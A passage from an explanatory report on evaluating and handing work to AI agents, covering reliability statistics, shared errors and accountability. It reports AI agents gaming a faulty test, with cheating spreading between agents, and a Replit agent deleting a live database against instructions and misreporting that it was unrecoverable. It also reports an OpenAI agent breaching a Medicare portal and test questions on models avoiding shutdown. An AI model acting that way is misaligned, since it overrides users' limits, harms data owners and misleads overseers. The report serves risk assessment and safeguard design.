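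### Agents at work in OpenAI's research

OpenAI has measured its agents on a much larger body of real work. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often they finish the tasks that its research staff give them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

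The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded unaided at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could explain part of the improvement. Suppose agents did only those two kinds of work, succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the others. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 10% to 40%, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without any agent getting better. An employer can avoid this problem by reporting each kind of task separately or by giving each kind the same weight in every period.

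The figures also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and people probably keep tasks they expect an agent to fail. For an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that analysis needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so the figures from the two reports do not form one series.

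Researchers find the agents useful. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep them. It also reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. The agents were therefore doing a growing part of the researchers' work but had not taken over their role.

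Monitoring training runs is the best candidate for its own probation. Before starting that probation, OpenAI would need to know what happened in the other 21% of cases. An agent that asks for help with a puzzling run takes up a few minutes of somebody's time, while one that reports a failing run as healthy can waste days of computing.

### When a pass expires

A passed probation, like a benchmark score, applies only to the configuration that was tested. Project Vend's second phase used a new model, new tools and new instructions, and the shop's results changed so much that the first phase was a poor guide to them. A failed probation can also become outdated, so a company that rejected an agent in 2025 has little reason to rely on that result now.

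Repeating four months of probation after every update would be impractical. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software, which manufacturers may want to retrain after approval. A manufacturer can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes each intended change and how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again if it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness need a new application.

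An employer could write a similar plan before probation starts:

| Change | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| New wording in the agent's emails to suppliers | A rerun of the benchmark |
| New version of the underlying model | The benchmark, a replay of last month's invoices, then two weeks in which a clerk approves every payment |
| Permission to change suppliers' bank details | A new probation for that duty |

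The manufacturer controls its own product and can describe a change in advance, but an employer that rents a general-purpose model may not know when the next version will arrive or how it will differ. The employer should therefore ask its supplier for notice of changes and for access to the old version until the new one has passed. If the supplier refuses, the employer should plan for a period of full approval after each update.

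### Taking the work back

The company can realistically remove the agent only if people with the time and skill to do the job can take over the next morning. It must also be able to cut off the agent's access at once, and the agent's records must be clear enough for a clerk to see which payments are half finished. Two clerks kept from a team of ten could not resume all the work, but they could pay the most urgent suppliers and train replacements.

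Commonwealth Bank of Australia could reverse a handover because it noticed the problem quickly. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. Within weeks it had to concede that calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It apologised and let the affected staff keep their jobs, move within the bank or leave.

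The bank's figure was weak evidence even if accurate. 2,000 calls a week across 45 jobs is about nine calls per person per working day. Removing those calls would free all 45 people only if each call took most of an hour, or if other work had also disappeared. A bot can also take 2,000 calls a week while the total number of calls keeps growing for other reasons. The bank needed to measure how much work was left for its staff.

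Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had more evidence, but most of it came from a single month. It announced in 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*). It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, made 25% fewer repeat inquiries and finished in under two minutes instead of 11.

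By May 2025 Klarna was recruiting people again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He had spent months boasting that the company's workforce had shrunk by more than a thousand people (Fortune, 2025). Klarna kept using AI but now wanted customers always to be able to reach a person.

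Klarna's figures for its assistant's first month could all have been true. But if the assistant mostly handled simple questions while human agents handled the difficult and angry customers, it could easily have matched their satisfaction scores. Fewer repeat inquiries could mean that the assistant solved more problems or that more customers gave up. Klarna could have distinguished between these explanations by randomly assigning similar inquiries to human agents and the assistant, then following the customers for several months.

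People who stay can also lose the skill they would need to work without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that started using AI to point out polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

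The six-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). However, the study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. It also covered only 19 doctors, all experienced, over a short period. If the effect is real, it should concern employers, because these doctors had never stopped doing colonoscopies. Clerks who spend their days approving an agent's payments may likewise lose the habit of spotting bad invoices themselves.

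The safest way to keep the skill is probably to have people do some of the work without the agent. A company that left a random share of suppliers with its clerks during the rollout can continue to do so through probation and afterwards. This keeps the clerks in practice and gives the company an up-to-date human baseline to compare the agent with.

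## Rare, severe and shared errors

An agent can finish its probation with the same error rate as the clerks and still cost the company far more, because the rate counts a late payment and a payment to a fraudster as one error each. The worst errors also tend to be the rarest, so a trial of a few months may not include any.

### Counting what errors cost

Suppose that a clerk and an agent each process 10,000 invoices and each get 200 of them wrong, an error rate of 2%.

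| Error | Cost of each | Clerk's errors | Clerk's loss | Agent's errors | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment | $20 | 150 | $3,000 | 190 | $3,800 |
| Duplicate payment | $500 | 50 | $25,000 | 9 | $4,500 |
| Payment to a fraudster | $100,000 | 0 | $0 | 1 | $100,000 |
| **Total** | | **200** | **$28,000** | **200** | **$108,300** |

The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss times its probability. If the table shows the true long-run frequencies, the expected loss per invoice is $2.80 for the clerk and $10.83 for the agent.

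Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, where the company chooses in advance what percentage of cases to count. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 invoices is ten invoices. The clerk's ten worst are all duplicate payments, with an average loss of $500. The agent's ten worst are the fraud and nine duplicates, with an average loss of $10,450.

The second measure is useful because two workers can have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. If the fraudster had taken only $19,700, the agent's expected loss would also have been $2.80 per invoice, but its ten worst invoices would still have cost $2,420 each on average. A large company might not care about the difference, but a small one that could not survive a single big loss should. So should a hospital, because small savings on other patients don't make up for one patient's serious injury. *READY or Not* lets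 an organisation set a limit on conditional value at risk, alongside its reliability target, when it decides which of an agent's cases people will review.

Both calculations depend on how often the fraud occurs, which is the number the company is least likely to have. A trial of 1,000 invoices has a 90% chance of containing no such payment. In that case, the agent would appear to lose about 83 cents per invoice, less than a third of the clerk's loss, and the company would choose the agent even though it costs more than the clerk.

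### The rule of three

A company can work out how common an error might be even if it has never seen one. Suppose the agent has handled *n* independent cases without a certain error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

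*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

By the statistical rule of three, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 cases without one, the number of cases in the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot. After 1,250 such cases, the total for the first two phases, it could be as high as 0.24%. At that rate, a system that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 240 serious errors a year.

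This limit is the highest error rate consistent with the record, and the true rate may be much lower or even zero. A single error raises the limit to about 4.7 / *n*, so one serious error in 1,250 cases would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.38%.

### Deaths on the road

Driving shows how quickly the required numbers grow. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, examines how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

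That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. If the cars do have fatal accidents, estimating their death rate to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles. If their true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer. If it is only 5% lower, they would have to drive 215 billion, since a smaller difference is harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Testing for less severe outcomes takes far less driving, and about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

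Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in the easiest case, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in five American metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. Crashes with a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, from about 58 to three. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, also found a large reduction. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The exception was Austin, where Waymo had the higher crash rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's newer figures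 for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a later period and a different kind of crash.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died in any crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. With one death, it would need about 435 million. Waymo also combines the miles of all its software versions, so the current version has driven fewer miles than the total.

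The drop in serious injuries is still good indirect evidence of fewer deaths. Most fatal crashes are severe, so a car that has very few severe crashes would need an unusual pattern of accidents to kill as many people as human drivers do. But this is an inference from injuries to deaths, and it depends on the roads being the same.

### The freeway suspension

In November 2026 Waymo lost permission to drive on California's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety".

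Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that its cars hit nothing (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company still restricted freeway driving in its other markets. The California ban was the second halt to freeway rides in the state that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo later issued a recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

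The good safety record and the suspension are compatible. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, because the company had driven too few freeway miles to analyse. A comparison that included freeways would probably have missed the problem too, because construction closures make up a tiny part of all driving and a car that enters one without hitting anybody does not add to the crash count.

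The regulator had more evidence for restricting Waymo's freeway driving than the number of incidents, none of which harmed anyone. Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones in May, and the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions meant to prevent a repeat. The recurrence was strong evidence that the correction had not worked, and the people at risk were road workers on foot. The order may increase the risk to some passengers, since those who can't take a Waymo on the freeway may ride with a more dangerous human driver. But it doesn't apply to city streets, where the evidence for the cars is strongest. To return to the freeways, Waymo has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, which is a more relevant test than another 100 million ordinary miles.

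### Two results from 1993

Aviation authorities want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets this standard. By the rule of three, it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand running in parallel.

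A common way around the difficulty of testing for rare failures is to have several teams write separate versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will rarely fail together. But the calculation depends on that independence, and proving that versions almost never fail together takes as much testing as proving the reliability of a single version.

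In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, published the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose that before testing, the company considers every error rate equally plausible. After *n* clean cases, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is approximately

*n* / (*n* + *m*).

An agent that has handled a given number of cases without a serious error has only an even chance of handling the same number again without one. After 1,250 such cases, its chance of getting through another 10,000 without a serious error is 11%.

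These odds are gloomy because they assume the company starts out knowing nothing about the agent. A message on a mailing list for safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock's calculation makes the same unrealistic assumption, because nobody would build a driverless car without taking precautions first. The writer and several colleagues instead calculated how much safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

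In a simple version of that calculation, the agent is either sound and makes a severe error once in 10,000 cases, or faulty and makes one in 500. A sound agent has a 90% chance of handling 1,000 cases without a severe error, and a faulty one has a 13.5% chance. If the company thought beforehand that the agent had a 10% chance of being faulty, a clean record reduces this to 1.6%. If it thought the chance was 50%, the same record reduces it to 13%.

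Earlier evidence, such as a thorough benchmark, can therefore make a short trial much more convincing. But according to the same message, strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start. A company that simply assumes its agent is probably sound will find almost any trial reassuring.

### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for a rare error, a company can estimate its rate from a benchmark that includes forged invoices. Suppose that the agent pays four out of 200 forgeries, or 2%, and that past records show one real forgery in every 5,000 invoices. The agent would then pay a forgery about once in

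5,000 / 0.02 = 250,000 invoices.

Four failures in 200 are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4.6%, so a more cautious estimate is one paid forgery in 109,000 invoices. To show this by counting live invoices instead, the company would need to process about 330,000 without paying a forgery. At 10,000 invoices a month, that would take over two and a half years.

This calculation assumes that the planted forgeries are as convincing as real ones and that past records include every real forgery. Fraudsters will change their methods once they learn what the agent accepts, so the company has to keep updating its test.

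Waymo researchers applied the same idea to fatal crashes. They reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the cars with a simulated Waymo. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method provides evidence about fatal situations without waiting for more deaths. It can't reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause, since people caused all the crashes in the sample.

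Testers can also have a computer search for inputs that make an agent fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones by searching the wrong inputs. A successful search proves that a failure is possible, which is enough reason to fix it, but doesn't show how often the company should expect that failure.

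### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues propose a way to estimate the risk of failures that have not yet appeared in testing. A model that handles a request safely once might still mishandle it on one attempt in a thousand, but an ordinary test records only the pass.

Their method has four steps.

1. Collect a sample of requests like those the model will get in use, such as 1,000.
2. For each request, estimate the probability of the bad behaviour, by repeating the request many times or by reading the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs.
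3. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and measure how fast the risk rises towards the top of the ranking.
4. Extend that trend to the number of requests expected in use.

The trend is regular, as the mathematics of extreme values predicts. If *p* is the probability that the riskiest request in a batch goes wrong, then −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the batch becomes ten times larger. Suppose *p* is 0.1% for a batch of 100 requests and 1% for a batch of 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, −log *p* has fallen from 3 to 2, so the factor is two-thirds. It should fall to 1.33 for 10,000 requests, which makes *p* 4.6%, and to 0.89 for 100,000, which makes *p* 13%. The company can therefore expect a serious weak spot in a large deployment, even though no request in its test failed more than once in 100 attempts.

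The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical or biological substances, using several Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. Some of the other forecasts missed by far more, so the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler one that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the most dangerous ones. Underestimates are the worse mistake because they make a developer too confident.

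A second set of tests more closely resembles a handover. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for a model, assigning it jobs in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as avoiding being shut down. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. The error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the sample had made the bad choice the more likely one, which are the cases where a company would need a forecast. Choosing an answer to a question is also very different from taking the action at work.

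The largest deployments in the study were at most about a thousand times the size of the sample, and the requests always came from the same source as the sample, so a company whose suppliers or customers change can't rely on the trend continuing. OpenAI's later replay method partly avoids this problem by using recent real requests, but it does not forecast failures too rare to appear in the sample.

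The main obstacle for an agent is cost, because running 1,000 invoices 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, though the company can stop early on invoices that show no sign of trouble. Identifying the ten riskiest invoices is useful even if the forecast is poor, because somebody can read them and see what they have in common.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand copies of an agent may all misread the same invoice, which is unlikely to happen with a thousand clerks who each misread one invoice in fifty.

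Suppose that *N* workers each process one invoice a day, each with error probability *p*. The average number of errors is *N* × *p*, whether or not the errors are related. What changes is how much the number varies from day to day. Each worker contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of workers adds more if their errors tend to coincide. If the correlation between any two workers' errors is *ρ*, the total variance is

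*N p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With 1,000 workers, the second part of the formula soon dominates.

| | Separate errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Average errors per day | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 70 | 140 |
| What a bad day looks like | Over 40 errors, less than one day in 10,000 | About 510 errors, one day in 50 | 1,000 errors, one day in 50 |

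The middle column shows an agent that gets 1% of invoices wrong on most days, but 51% on one day in 50, when something unusual happens, such as a large supplier changing its invoice layout. Its average error rate is 2%, the same as the clerks'. A department that can correct 40 mistakes a day would almost always cope with the clerks' errors but would be overwhelmed on the agent's bad days.

Shared errors also make a trial much less informative than its size suggests. If the correlation between copies' errors is 0.25, testing 1,000 copies on a single day gives about as much information about the average error rate as four independent cases. The company learns very little about how the copies perform on other days. To rule out bad days as common as one in 50, it would need about 150 days without one, by the rule of three. The three Waymo cars that entered the same closure may be an example of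 shared errors, since cars with the same software are likely to misread the same road layout.

Using a different model for some of the work, or to check the first one, may reduce the correlation between errors but is unlikely to remove it. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. In a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because different students found the same parts of the problem difficult. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they may have similar weaknesses. A company can measure how much two models' errors overlap by giving both the same test cases and counting how often they fail together.

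The company can also limit how many copies receive a change at once. If it gives a new version of the model to 5% of the copies first, a fault that appears within days affects only those. This would not help with changes made outside the company, such as the supplier's new layout, which reach every copy at once.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that work together can also copy errors from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the study counted as cheating.

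In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheat and 64 honest agents in each. Each agent worked on the problem for five rounds and could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Within three rounds of the first exposure, the share of cheats grew to 30% in networks whose honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where they posted warnings about the faulty test.

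Comparing neighbours can't prove by itself that agents copied each other, but smaller experiments that varied what agents saw found the same effect. When a shared record listed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Labelling the cheat as rejected helped but didn't stop the cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, possibly because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the test.

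The problem did not affect every model or every task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one bad test. The rates therefore do not apply directly to an accounts department.

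Even so, the study shows that the usual tests of single agents can miss how agents behave in a group. When one model's agents worked alone, 7% cheated, and a company that had seen only that result would not have predicted what they did together. Agents that will share files or messages at work need to share them during the trial as well. The company should probably also remove rejected work from the shared record instead of only marking it. Starting each job with a fresh agent may help too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

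### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to his public account, he had told the agent to make no changes without his permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself.

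Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. If they had already been separate, the agent could have deleted only a practice copy. An agent can fail to follow an instruction like Lemkin's, but it can't delete a live database that it has no access to, however badly it reasons. If an agent needs to change live data, a company can withhold permission to delete, or delay deletions for a day so that somebody can cancel them. The company also needs backups that the agent can't reach.

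Limits of this kind work even when no one knows how often the agent will fail. In the table of losses at the start, the agent's single payment to a fraudster accounted for $100,000 of its $108,300. If the company required a clerk to approve any payment above $5,000, and the clerk stopped this one, the fraudster could take at most $5,000 without approval. The agent's total loss would then be at most $13,300, or $1.33 per invoice. That would make the agent cheaper than the clerk, before counting the time spent on approvals, and the company would not need to run hundreds of thousands of invoices to find out how rare the fraud was.

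As well as a limit on each payment, the company needs a daily limit on the total that all copies of the agent can pay to new accounts. Without the daily limit, a fraudster could get around the payment limit by sending 20 invoices for $5,000 each, and a thousand copies that all accept the same forgery could pay out $5 million in a morning without any of them exceeding the payment limit. The payment system has to enforce the daily limit because no copy has access to the others' payments.

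## Who answers for the agent's mistakes

Spending limits cap the cost of an agent's mistakes, but some mistakes will still harm people outside the company. When a clerk makes one, the victim can claim against the company, and the company can question, retrain or dismiss the clerk. If an agent does the job, other people have to take on part of the clerk's accountability, and the company should decide who they are before the handover.

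### What accountability does

Making a clerk answer for mistakes serves four purposes. The risk of dismissal deters carelessness, and a claim against the employer compensates the victim. Questioning the clerk produces an explanation, which the company needs to prevent a repeat and victims often want for its own sake. Dismissal removes a clerk who is unfit for the job.

An agent can contribute to only some of these. The rest has to come from its deployer (the organisation that puts it to work), its maker or an insurer.

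| Purpose | What the agent can supply | What others must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring carelessness | Nothing, since it has no savings or career to lose | Penalties that cost the deployer or maker more than carelessness saves them |
| Compensating victims | Nothing | Money from the deployer, the maker or an insurer |
| Explaining what happened | A log of its actions, and its own account of them | The deployer's records of tests and permissions, and the maker's knowledge of the model |
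| Removing the unfit | Nothing | The deployer cuts off its access, and the maker corrects or withdraws the model |

The agent's own account needs checking. The Replit agent, for example, was wrong about whether its user could recover the deleted database. A log of the files the agent opened and the commands it ran is better evidence, as long as the agent can't edit the log.

Switching off a faulty agent also differs from dismissing a person, because the same model keeps working for the maker's other customers. They may not learn of the fault unless the company that switched it off reports it.

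### The responsibility gap

An accountability gap exists when someone suffers harm and there is no person or body that anyone can fairly or effectively make answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn create such gaps. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, and they control it only if they can predict its behaviour.
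2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict its future behaviour.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
4. The machine can't bear responsibility itself.
5. If society uses such machines, nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

Matthias thought that giving up these machines was "not a realistic option", and that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close the gap.

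The usual reply is that whoever chose to deploy the machine can answer for it. Nobody can predict which invoices an agent will get wrong, but a company that has run a proper trial knows roughly how many. If the agent has a 2% error rate and handles 10,000 invoices a month, the company has in effect decided to accept about 200 monthly errors. The company controls that decision, if not each error. The first premise is also stricter than ordinary practice. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the driver's employer usually has to pay, although no manager could have predicted the accident.

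This reply shows who should pay and explain, but not always who deserves blame. Suppose a company tested its agent thoroughly and limited its permissions, and a very rare error still harmed someone. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, just as nobody may be at fault when a careful surgeon's patient suffers a rare complication. Having no one to blame seems tolerable in both cases if the victim receives compensation and an honest explanation.

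Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute to the same error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the more difficult it is to say who is responsible for a failure. One firm may supply the model, another the software around it, and the deployer the permissions. Each can say its own part worked as designed. The deployer should generally answer to the victim first, because it chose the combination and the victim has no way to work out which part failed. The deployer also needs a right to recover money from the model's maker, or the maker could sell a faulty model and leave its customers to pay for the damage.

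### The supervisor who takes the blame

Many deployers fill the gap by naming a supervisor who is responsible for whatever the agent does, which can be unfair to the supervisor. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) studied well-known accidents in automated systems and how the media covered them. Elish's term compares the supervisor to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry.

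One of her cases is the Air France crash of 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. They made mistakes, but the disconnection had forced them to take over suddenly, with unreliable readings, in a situation where they had rarely practised flying by hand.

A company can check whether a supervisor is really in a position to answer for the agent by looking at four things:

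- Time. The supervisor can examine a decision before it takes effect.
- Information. The supervisor sees the original documents as well as the agent's summary of them.
- Authority. The supervisor can stop the agent without asking permission or being punished for the delay.
- Skill. The supervisor still knows how to do the work and practises it.

If any of these is missing, the supervisor can't reliably prevent the agent's errors, and whoever designed the arrangement should take the blame. Suppose a clerk has to approve 600 of an agent's payments in an eight-hour day, and a proper check takes three minutes. The clerk has time to check only 160 of them. The manager who set the workload is responsible for the other 440 going through unchecked, even though the clerk's name is on every approval.

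Passing the test makes it fair to ask the supervisor why they missed a mistake. The supervisor may still miss some, since reviewers tend to defer to the agent.

### What the law already decides

The best-known ruling about a company's responsibility for its AI concerns a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

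In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

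Other courts don't have to follow the decision, and it leaves companies a possible defence. Moffatt won because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline didn't tell the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. A company with a good record of testing could argue that it had been careful, so the evidence it collects for a handover may later help it in court. If that argument succeeded, though, a customer in Moffatt's position might get nothing.

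Under a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker Botts. This rules out Matthias's conclusion as a legal excuse there. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* lists the state's labour federation among the supporters, and the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

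AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025) doesn't make anyone automatically liable, since defendants can still dispute that their system caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or point to somebody else's share of the fault. Testing can therefore hurt a company as well as help it. If its own benchmark showed that the agent pays 2% of forged invoices, the company can hardly call a paid forgery unforeseeable. But if a company avoids testing for this reason, a court could treat that as carelessness in itself.

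The European Union's new product liability directive puts more of the burden on makers. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect if the maker withholds relevant evidence, or if a defect is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

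The directive covers people rather than companies, and harm such as injury and property damage rather than lost income alone. It could therefore help a patient injured by a prescription agent, but not a supplier that an agent paid late. Makers can also generally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which may leave part of the gap open for new kinds of failure.

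Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility from the user to a company. While an authorised car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives. Instead, the company that obtained the authorisation answers to the regulator, which can fine it or suspend the authorisation. The person is still responsible for things like insuring the car, and for taking over when the car signals them to, but it must give them enough time. Under an earlier law, the insurer pays victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

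This scheme fits the four-part test well. It doesn't hold a passenger responsible for a manoeuvre they had no chance to prevent, and it establishes before the first journey which company will answer for mistakes. An employer could do the same in its contract with the maker of an agent.

### The Medicare breach

None of these rules helps if the victim doesn't know that an agent caused the harm. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another government agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files on the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

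Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises documents released to parliament that show long delays in reporting the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

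OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and wrote that one way it intended to "take accountability" was to help develop practical approaches to disclosing such incidents. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer also apologised to members of parliament.

The agent was part of OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, so nobody had given it a role at an outside organisation. The delay still matters for handovers because only OpenAI had the records that could explain the breach. It took almost eight weeks to find the incident in them and another four to tell the victim. A company that rents an agent should require its maker to report serious faults to a named person within a fixed number of days. The company should accept the same duty towards its own customers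 and suppliers.

### California's case against OpenAI

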